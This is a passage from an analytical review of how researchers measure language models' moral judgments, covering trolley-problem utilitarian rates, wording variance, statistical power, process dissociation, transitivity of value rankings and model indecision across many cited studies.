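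A study can measure run noise by repeating only some of its dilemmas. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs of selected tasks. They use disagreements between the repeated runs to limit the estimated error, so the confidence interval is narrower when the runs mostly agree.

### GPT-4o against o3-mini on six wordings

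On the six trolley wordings, GPT-4o answered Yes in 14%, 14%, 100%, 100%, 99% and 38% of runs, while o3-mini answered Yes in 100% of runs on all six. The average gap between the models is 39 percentage points. GPT-4o's rates have a standard deviation of 43 points across wordings, whereas a rate estimated from 100 runs of one wording has a standard error of at most 5 points.

With only run noise counted, the gap has a standard error of 1.2 points and is 34 standard errors from zero. That calculation is right for these six wordings, but for a claim about trolley wordings in general, the standard error is 43.4/√6, or 17.7 points. The t-statistic is then 2.2 on 5 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.08 and a 95% interval from −6 to 85 points. Even unlimited runs of these six wordings would barely change this result. Spreading the same 600 calls per model over 60 wordings, with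 10 runs each, would have given a standard error of 5.7 points if the new wordings varied as much as these.

The much smaller gap between o3-mini and o3 is also statistically significant on the same test. o3-mini's rate is 6 points higher on average and always 2 to 14 points higher, so t is 3.3 and p is 0.02.

If o3-mini really answers Yes to every wording of the trolley problem, GPT-4o can't exceed it on any, and a single wording with a rate of 14% is enough to make GPT-4o's average lower. GPT-4o would then be less utilitarian than o3-mini on this problem, despite the p-value of 0.08. The six wordings can't establish the size of the gap, though. The t-test also assumes roughly normal data, and gaps of 86, 86, 0, 0, 1 and 62 percentage points are far from normal. A permutation test that flips the signs of the gaps gives a p-value of 0.125.

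If the true average gap and its spread match these data, a study with six wordings would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 12 wordings. With the same spread, detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 150 wordings.

### Why the six wordings aren't a random sample

These calculations treat the wordings as random draws from a larger population, but Himmelreich chose each one to test a particular concern, such as answer order or the use of "I". He describes the logic as convergent validation, in which agreement between different methods of measurement is evidence that they measure the same thing. A standard error for wordings in general requires randomly chosen wordings, though convergent validation does not.

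Two pairs of wordings also differ only in the order of "Yes" and "No", and GPT-4o's rate was the same within each pair. Counting each pair as one wording leaves four gaps (86, 0, 1 and 62 points) and raises the p-value to 0.19. Adding the negated wording, which had a 45-point gap, to the original six lowers the p-value to 0.04. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on which wordings the researcher counts.

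The average has the same problem. GPT-4o's mean rate of 61% gives equal weight to six prompts, two of which describe the scenario in full. More prompts of that kind would have raised the mean, and more prompts that only name the problem would probably have lowered it. No mix of prompts is correct unless the researcher first defines a population of prompts, such as the ways real users ask about the trolley problem.

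The size of the wording component depends on which changes a researcher includes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models as agents in an insider-trading scenario, with 300 runs per model and version. Among the four models that engaged with the scenario, changing the stock ticker or the manager's name had small effects (Cramér's V of 0.11 to 0.16), while changing the wording and sentence structure had much larger effects (above 0.53). DeepSeek V3.1's rates differed by up to 70.7 percentage points between versions. A researcher who varied only the names would have found a small wording component and concluded that one wording was nearly enough.

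### Estimates from ratings and benchmarks

Several studies from 2026 estimate variance components for language models on ratings and benchmarks. They don't cover moral dilemmas, so their methods are more applicable here than their estimates.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 ratings of how appropriate language learners' written requests were. The simulated data illustrate the method but don't show how real models behave. Repeated runs with one model and one prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.93. The generalizability coefficient also counts disagreements between models and prompts as error. It is the variance between requests divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, and for a single rating it was only 0.74. Four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88, while five runs of one prompt and model raised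 it only to 0.78.

Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked paraphrases, because a variance estimated from three or four is very imprecise. A paraphrase that changes what the question measures counts as a different instrument, so "Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" don't belong in the same sample.

Messing (2026) used real benchmarks in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between the three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with five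 prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

More data can make a naive confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. On Chatbot Arena, which compares pairs of model replies, Messing found that nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt covered the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches. As matches were added, the intervals narrowed around the average for that judge and prompt, which differed from the average over all judges and prompts.

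The share of variance attributed to wording can depend heavily on which prompts a study treats as equivalent. In Messing's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, four prompts together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Including it and marking those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

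The choice of model can affect scores as much as the text being rated. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers rate 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts and 33.4% from some models scoring consistently higher than others. The remaining 32.2% arose mostly because the gaps between models varied from transcript to transcript. These are shares of the variance of single scores, so they aren't comparable with Messing's shares of the variance of an average.

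Consistent differences between models don't count as error if the aim is to rank transcripts, because they shift every transcript's score equally. With the average shares, the mean of seven models then has a reliability of 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2/7), or 0.88. If the level of the score matters, the differences do count as error, and the reliability falls to 34.4/(34.4 + 65.6/7), or 0.79. In dilemma studies, the first figure applies to the question of which dilemmas get the most Yes replies, and the second to the question of how utilitarian language models are on average.

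All these methods require deciding which factors are samples and which are fixed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as samples from a wider set of common ones and uses a Bayesian model to put an interval around each reliability, which is sensible with only three strategies. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose their judges deliberately. That is also appropriate for comparing GPT-4o with o3-mini, but not for comparing kinds of models.

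### Larger models

When a study tests whether larger models or reasoning models are more utilitarian, its sample is the models, so its precision depends mainly on how many it includes. Suppose the true rates of models of the same kind have a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the trolley estimates. Detecting a 10-point difference between two kinds with 80% power would then take about 42 independent models of each kind, even if every rate were known exactly.

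The design effect also applies to models from one developer, which often share training data and methods. If a study has 20 models, four from each of five developers, and the correlation within developers is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The 20 models then provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tests its main claim about model size with the wrong unit of analysis. It assigned moral stages to 13 models' explanations, covering six dilemmas under three prompts each, and reports the effect of size as F(2, 229) = 6.05, with p = 0.003. The 229 degrees of freedom come from 234 observations, but size varies only between the 13 models. With models as the unit, the same analysis would have 8 degrees of freedom and a significance threshold of 4.46. Each model contributes 18 observations, so a correlation of about 0.02 between observations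 from the same model would bring F below that threshold. The true correlation is probably much higher, since the study describes each model's answers as nearly identical across dilemmas.

The study also reports a rank correlation of 0.52 between size and average stage, with p < 0.05, but the two-sided p-value for that correlation with 13 models is about 0.07.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on self-driving car dilemmas, with 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios per model. They estimated how strongly each of nine attributes, such as the number of people or their age, affected a model's choices. They then calculated the distance between each model's nine estimates and those for people. Among the open models, larger ones were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 (p = 0.0076).

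That p-value corresponds to about 23 independent models, but the open models come from only six developers, and most belong to Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family. With six independent units, a correlation of the same size would have a p-value of about 0.27. That p-value is too pessimistic, because comparing sizes within a family is also informative. The Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 for those with 1 and 3 billion. But two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, versions 3 and 3.1, had distances of 0.8 and 1.6, so an update at constant size made as much difference as the whole range of sizes.

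Tens of thousands of scenarios per model can't resolve this. The scenarios also followed the method of Takemoto's earlier study. Oh and Demberg found that attributes in that study were split unevenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the same imbalance may have affected these results.

### Reasoning models

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues examined the reasons models give. They wrote 640 self-driving car dilemmas that varied the age, gender, social status, fitness and number of the people at risk, and collected five replies per dilemma from most models. A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 categories, eight consequentialist (such as "maximise the number of lives") and eight deontological (such as "save the vulnerable"). The score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological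 ones.

On average, models' reasoning before a decision was less consequentialist (a score of 0.05) than their explanations after one (0.23). Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning first tends to favour deontological principles, but the data better support this weaker claim, because 0.05 is still slightly on the consequentialist side. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first also saved the larger one 79% of the time, against 64% for models that explained themselves afterwards.

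The score did not correlate significantly with general ability as measured by MMLU (r = −0.23, p = 0.22). These figures imply about 30 models, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.14. The study therefore can't rule out that more capable models use considerably fewer consequentialist reasons.

To test the effect of reasoning training, Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons (p = 0.041) and saved the larger group more often (p = 0.043). These tests correctly use the six pairs as the unit, not the thousands of replies. But neither result would be significant after Holm's correction for two tests, and the pairs aren't independent. Three of the reasoning models are Alibaba's, and the other three are DeepSeek R1 and two Llama models trained on its outputs.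 The reasons score rose by an average of 0.22 in the Alibaba group and 0.11 in the DeepSeek group, but with only two groups as units, the p-value is 0.21.

The prompts also differed, since the ordinary models were asked to reason step by step and then decide, while the reasoning models were asked only for a decision. Some pairs, such as QwQ 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B, also have different weights.

Madur's method of switching reasoning on and off in the same model avoids most of these problems. If the effect of reasoning varied between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, five independent models would be enough to detect an average shift of 10 points. Madur's study used five models, which is still few for a general claim. Even if all five had shifted in the same direction, a sign test, which counts only directions, would give a p-value of 0.0625.

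Madur also reports that, on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed, reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 (p = 0.026). This increase is not significant after correction for the study's other tests, and selecting scenarios for their initial disagreement made an increase more likely. On the other 79 scenarios, the models had agreed completely, so agreement could not rise. Over all the scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, went from 0.78 to 0.79. It would have reached about 0.84 if agreement on the 79 had stayed complete, so new disagreements there offset most of the gain on the disputed scenarios.

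### Do models share a moral outlook?

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) makes the still broader claim that language models share a core moral structure. Each of 39 models rated, from 0 to 5, its agreement with five statements, such as one on whether it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. In 160 further rounds, each model chose one of 100 sets of answers. The sets in each round followed a different rule for trading one answer off against another, much as shoppers must choose between goods at different prices.

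Economists test whether someone has stable preferences by checking whether their choices contradict each other. If a shopper picks apples when pears are affordable, and later picks pears when apples are affordable, no fixed ranking of the two explains both choices. Seror measured how close each model came to avoiding such contradictions and compared the result with 1,000 datasets of random choices. A model passed at the 5% level if it was at least as consistent as the top 5% of these datasets.

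Seven of the 39 models passed. If every model chose at random, about two would be expected to pass, and seven or more would pass only about 0.3% of the time, assuming the models were independent. Some models therefore probably have fairly stable preferences, but one or two of the seven may have passed by luck. Seror points out that every provider had at least one model pass. This is weak evidence about providers, because a provider with eight models that all chose at random would have a 34% chance of at least one pass.

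Seror then built 500 datasets by combining random subsets of the seven models' choices, and in each one grouped models whose choices a single set of preferences could roughly explain. Depending on the pair, two models landed in the same group in 24% to 48% of the datasets. Seror interprets this as a shared core with meaningful variation. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two models choosing at random would land in the same group. They also don't measure whether models make the same choices, since two models can choose differently and still fit the same set of preferences.

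The two Llama models were the least similar to the rest, which Seror attributes to possible differences in Meta's training data or methods. But two models are very little evidence about a developer, and one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, is very small and answered 0 to all five statements when it had a free choice. It could differ from the others because of its size as easily as because of its developer. Separating these explanations would require testing small and large models from several developers.

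## What a utilitarian rate does and does not measure

More runs, dilemmas and wordings make a utilitarian rate more precise, but a precise rate can still reveal little about a model's morals. Psychologists distinguish reliability (how closely repeated measurements agree) from validity (whether a measurement measures what researchers think it does). A program that always answers "Yes" has a utilitarian rate of 100% on the trolley problem every time, but it has no moral view. GPT-4o-mini came close to this, since it nearly always answered "Yes" both when asked about pulling the lever and when asked about not pulling it.

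Reliability limits validity because, if a score is a true score plus random error, its correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Gemini 2.0 Flash's wrongness ratings had a reliability (ICC) of 0.51, so a single set of them could correlate at most 0.71 with any other measure of its moral views. Higher reliability raises this maximum, but the actual correlation can still be zero.

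De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged to be better. On the high-ambiguity scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues, reversing the options changed 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the model still sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story, in 44.0% of everyday conflicts, compared with 45.3% before training. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This was one small model and one training method, but it shows that consistency can improve while other measures of moral judgment stay flat or get worse.

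### Willingness to harm and concern for welfare

A model that reliably endorses sacrifice might still not be utilitarian in the philosophical sense. *Sidetracked by trolleys* argues that the core of utilitarianism is to impartially maximise everyone's good, and that utilitarians reject particular moral rules only as a consequence of that aim. Egoists, who don't share that aim, also reject many of the same rules.

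Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who endorse sacrifice care more about the greater good. In one study, 194 people judged four dilemmas like the footbridge case. Those who endorsed sacrifice more often scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire (r = 0.29) and were more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account (r = 0.25). In another study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who endorsed sacrifice more often gave slightly less (r = −0.12) and were no more likely to identify with humanity as a whole.

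Kahane and colleagues conclude that utilitarian judgments often reflect a calculating, egoist outlook. The evidence is modest, since a correlation of 0.29 leaves about 92% of the variation in answers unexplained. The more important result is that they found no positive link between these judgments and impartial concern, even after controlling for psychopathy.

The distinction between accepting harm and being impartial applies to language models, even though correlations between people's traits don't. In Bolzoni and Capraro's study, GPT-5.5 accepted abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but firmly rejected abusing a woman. An impartial maximiser would rate the two cases the same. GPT-5.5 would have appeared strongly utilitarian in a study that used only the male victim.

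A low rate can mislead too, since most models in the Greatest Good Benchmark rejected instrumental harm but endorsed impartial beneficence. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* treats these as separate dimensions of utilitarian psychology. It notes that people who gave a kidney to a stranger, an extreme form of impartial help, have more empathic concern than others, whereas Kahane and colleagues found that people who endorse sacrifice have less.

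Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, reply that they call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the motive or philosophy behind it. They also found that philosophers who identify as utilitarian or consequentialist were especially likely to endorse sacrifice. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* calls it a non sequitur to conclude that everyone who endorses sacrifice accepts utilitarianism. On Conway and colleagues' definition, a utilitarian rate is a valid count of answers that favour the greater good, and is doubtful only as a measure of why a model gives them.

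### Separating two inclinations

A single rate puts utilitarian and deontological inclinations at opposite ends of one scale. A model that endorses harm in 40% of runs might be weighing outcomes against a rule, or it might answer Yes to any question 40% of the time. Process dissociation can distinguish these cases. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, adapted this method from memory research to moral dilemmas.

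Process dissociation needs two versions of each dilemma. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, give the example of a driver who can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. This version is incongruent, because swerving has the better outcome but breaks a rule against harm. In the congruent version, swerving would hit a group of children, so it would have the worse outcome and also break the rule.

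The method assumes that the outcome determines the answer with probability U. If it doesn't, the rule against harm determines the answer with probability D, and in all remaining cases the respondent accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

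U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

These invented models show what the extra version adds:

| Behaviour | Rejects harm, incongruent | Rejects harm, congruent | Utilitarian rate | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | undefined |
| Always answers Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighs outcomes against a rule | 60% | 100% | 40% | 0.4 | 1 |
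| Answers Yes at random 40% of the time | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always answers No | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

U detects a model that always answers Yes, but a model that always answers No gets the same scores as a strict follower of the rule. This is a serious weakness when U is used on language models, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered No both when Huang asked if it approved and when asked if it opposed.

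The CNI model, introduced by Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, adds a general preference for inaction. Fitting it also requires dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) included such a set among the 12 scenarios given to ChatGPT and Claude. In two versions, a hospital director could take their own son off a ventilator to help five other patients. In the other two, the director could transfer the son to a better hospital at some risk to nurses. Both language models switched between utilitarian and deontological answers depending on the scenario. Yes always meant acting in these questions, so an estimated preference for inaction would include any tendency to answer "No" regardless of what it meant. To separate the two, a study would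 also need questions in which "No" means acting.

There is good evidence that U and D measure different things in people. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered only U and that encouraging empathy raised only D. Conway and colleagues later used the method to reanalyse the link with antisocial traits, and found that these traits predicted a lower D but not a higher U. The correlations with psychopathy that Kahane and colleagues found may therefore reflect weaker aversion to harm rather than greater concern for outcomes. The meaning of D is less clear. Ludwig and colleagues note that it can reflect either an emotional aversion or an explicit principle. For a language model, it is safest to treat D as the tendency to reject harm when outcomes don't decide the answer.

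Pfeffer et al. and Himmelreich both used only incongruent dilemmas, so their data can't be used to estimate U or D. Adding a congruent lever case, in which pulling the lever diverts the trolley from one person to five, would require only one more cell per model.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used process dissociation on people who had talked to a language model. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones, and 124 participants each discussed 20 dilemmas with one version. The utilitarian version raised participants' utilitarian scores (U) but not their deontological scores (D), and the deontological version did the reverse. The two groups' U scores differed by 0.98 standard deviations right after the conversations and by 0.73 two weeks later. The researchers tested participants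 on the same dilemmas they had discussed, so participants may partly have remembered the arguments. Still, the experiment supports the view that a model's choices matter whatever produces them, because its answers can influence users.

### A test of whether models rank moral values

If a model weighs moral values, its choices should fit some ranking of them. The choices should be transitive, meaning that if the model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026).

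One study used short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. Each prompt presented two violations and asked which was morally worse, with "1" or "2" as the answer. The study tested all 21 pairs of principles with six sets of descriptions, ranging from most to least severe, and in both presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per language model. The probability of each answer was read from the model's first token, so the data had no run-to-run noise.

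Because these probabilities are rarely exactly 0 or 1, there are several ways to define a transitive chooser. The study used three:

| Type of chooser | Requirement | Sets that passed, of 60 | GPT-5.2, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking agrees with every pair at least 50% of the time | 36 | 10 |
| High certainty | One ranking agrees with every pair at least 90% of the time | 8 | 6 |
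| General random utility | The chooser draws a complete ranking at random each time, from a fixed mixture | 13 | 5 |

None of the five language models met any requirement in all 12 sets. GPT-5.2 came closest. DeepSeek V3.2 met the weak requirement in 9 sets but did not meet the 90% requirement in any. Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast met the weak requirement in 17 of 36 sets combined. The study excluded Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities. It ran every model without reasoning, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

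The weak requirement is hard to meet by luck. Only 7! of the 2²¹ possible patterns of preferences fit a ranking, so coin flips would meet it 0.24% of the time. The 36 of 60 sets that passed are therefore strong evidence of structure, but not necessarily of moral structure. If every pair presented its principles in the order of one master list, a model that always chose "1" would pass all three tests, and its ranking would be that list. Reversing the pairs would then reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened in one of Grok's sets, where physical care moved from first place to sixth. Across all models, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

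Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's probabilities for every pair across its 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the weak and the random-utility requirements. Their average rankings all placed violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Gemini's average satisfied the random-utility requirement, although none of its 12 sets did.

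Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact, but this may be too strong. Suppose a model prefers x to y with probability 0.6, and the order of the options raises or lowers that probability by 0.2. The model then favours x in one order (0.8) and y in the other (0.4), but the average is still 0.6. Averaging can therefore reveal a real ranking as well as create a false one. It is also uncertain what the ranking reflects. The physical-care violations were more severe than the loyalty violations in every set, so severity alone could explain why physical care came first and loyalty last.

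### What a 60/40 split could mean

If a model recommends an action in 60% of runs, the split could be noise around a settled stance, a mixture of two stances or real indecision. A single pair of options can't distinguish these explanations, but related pairs can help. Suppose a model chooses x over y in 60% of runs and y over z in 60%. If it has one ranking and sometimes departs from it, it should choose x over z at least half the time, but if it draws a new ranking for each run, it could choose x over z only 40% of the time.

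With an open reasoning model, researchers could hold each chain of reasoning fixed and sample the final answer repeatedly. This would show whether the split arises because different chains settle on different answers, or whether the answer still varies after the reasoning is done.

Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in June 2026, asked language models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered 14 such questions 60 times. In existing data from people, 17.3% of choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models.

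That comparison mixes disagreement between people with variation within one model. Dickerson and colleagues defend it by arguing that the spread of a model's answers matters because many users put questions to the same deployed system. But the comparison can't show that individual people were undecided, so the study added the option to flip a coin. People chose the coin fairly often in nearly every scenario. The models rarely did, and they also rarely chose the alternatives that researchers tried in its place, "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the option most, but still much less than people.

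The models are old, and a newer study by Hosseini and colleagues, in which models usually chose random selection, suggests that the result isn't general. A coin flip can also express a firm view, such as that both patients have an equal claim. People's reasons for choosing a coin flip are uncertain too. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a university news article, Hosseini suggests that people may not want to accept agency over the outcome.

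Training a model to express indecision more often doesn't ensure that it does so in the same cases as people. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on people's decisions, including decisions to flip a coin. The models began to choose coin flips, but more than 60% of these were in cases where people had made a choice. The models also failed to choose a flip in more than 75% of the cases where people had.

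### More than two options

A forced choice shows which of two actions a model prefers, but not whether it would recommend either if it could suggest something else. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise between the original actions, and the other reframed the problem, for example by considering someone the original options ignored. Given all four options, people and most of the 15 language models chose the compromise most often.

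The models chose one of the two added options in 41% of cases when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. When people made the choice, the rates were 60% and 62%. The two groups of additions belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the models' gap, but people's nearly equal rates make this less likely. The models' choices may partly measure a preference for the style of AI-written options.

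The classic trolley problem rules out compromise, so adding a compromise option would change the question. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became much less willing to divert the trolley when they could sacrifice themselves instead. Real users' problems seldom have exactly two solutions, which is a reason not to treat a binary rate as a forecast of how a model will behave when it gives advice.

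### Altered versions of familiar scenarios

The trolley problem is so famous that a model may reproduce common answers to it regardless of the details. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this on 30 short descriptions of behaviour from published studies. They changed the meaning of each description by altering a few words, and had 374 people and four language models rate how ethical the behaviour was, from −4 to 4.

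The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original texts, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered texts. For example, people rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. On average, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

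The drop in correlation somewhat exaggerates the change. Nearly all the original behaviours were clearly good or clearly bad, so a rater could achieve a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. People's average ratings of the altered texts were closer together, and some of those texts were strange, such as one about rescuing a tree from a kitten. But the prisoner example is a clear failure to respond to meaning. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. Congruent versions of the dilemmas, which process dissociation requires, would provide a similar test, because a model that repeats the famous answer will still pull the lever when doing so kills five people to save one.

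A model that matches people's averages may still judge differently from them. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five language models about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the doctor's moral character as people did, but described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

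### A hidden disposition or a new answer each time

A model's answers may change with the prompt because each prompt imperfectly measures a stable disposition, or because the model constructs a new answer each time. If there is a stable disposition, averaging over many wordings gets closer to it. Otherwise, the average only describes the model's answers to the prompts the researcher chose.

Differences in a model's answers across dilemmas don't settle which of these explanations is right. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, nearly all models broke a rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed one in the doctor dilemma. Samway and colleagues found that more capable models gave more deontological reasons when the groups at risk were equal in size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed. A model with a stable disposition can take such differences into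 account. A stable disposition is harder to reconcile with answers that change for morally irrelevant reasons, such as the order of two options, though Wasson and colleagues point out that people's moral judgments also shift with order.

Himmelreich's data offer a small test. If each model has a general disposition, averaging over wordings should put the models in a similar order on different dilemmas. These are the percentages of Yes replies for the four wordings that both dilemmas share:

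| | o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, average | 100 | 97 | 93 | 57 |
| Footbridge, average | 32 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| Footbridge, original wording only | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The two averages rank the models in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. The original footbridge wording alone gives a different order. The matching order of the averages is only weak evidence of a disposition, because GPT-4o-mini's footbridge average comes almost entirely from the wording that asks about permissibility. Without that wording, its average falls to 2%, o3's rises to 18%, and the orders no longer match.

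A stronger test would use a model's average on one set of prompts to predict its answers to unfamiliar dilemmas, or its actions as an agent. If the average reflects a disposition, it should predict all of these, but if the model constructs its answers from each prompt, the average should be predictive only when the new prompts resemble the old ones.
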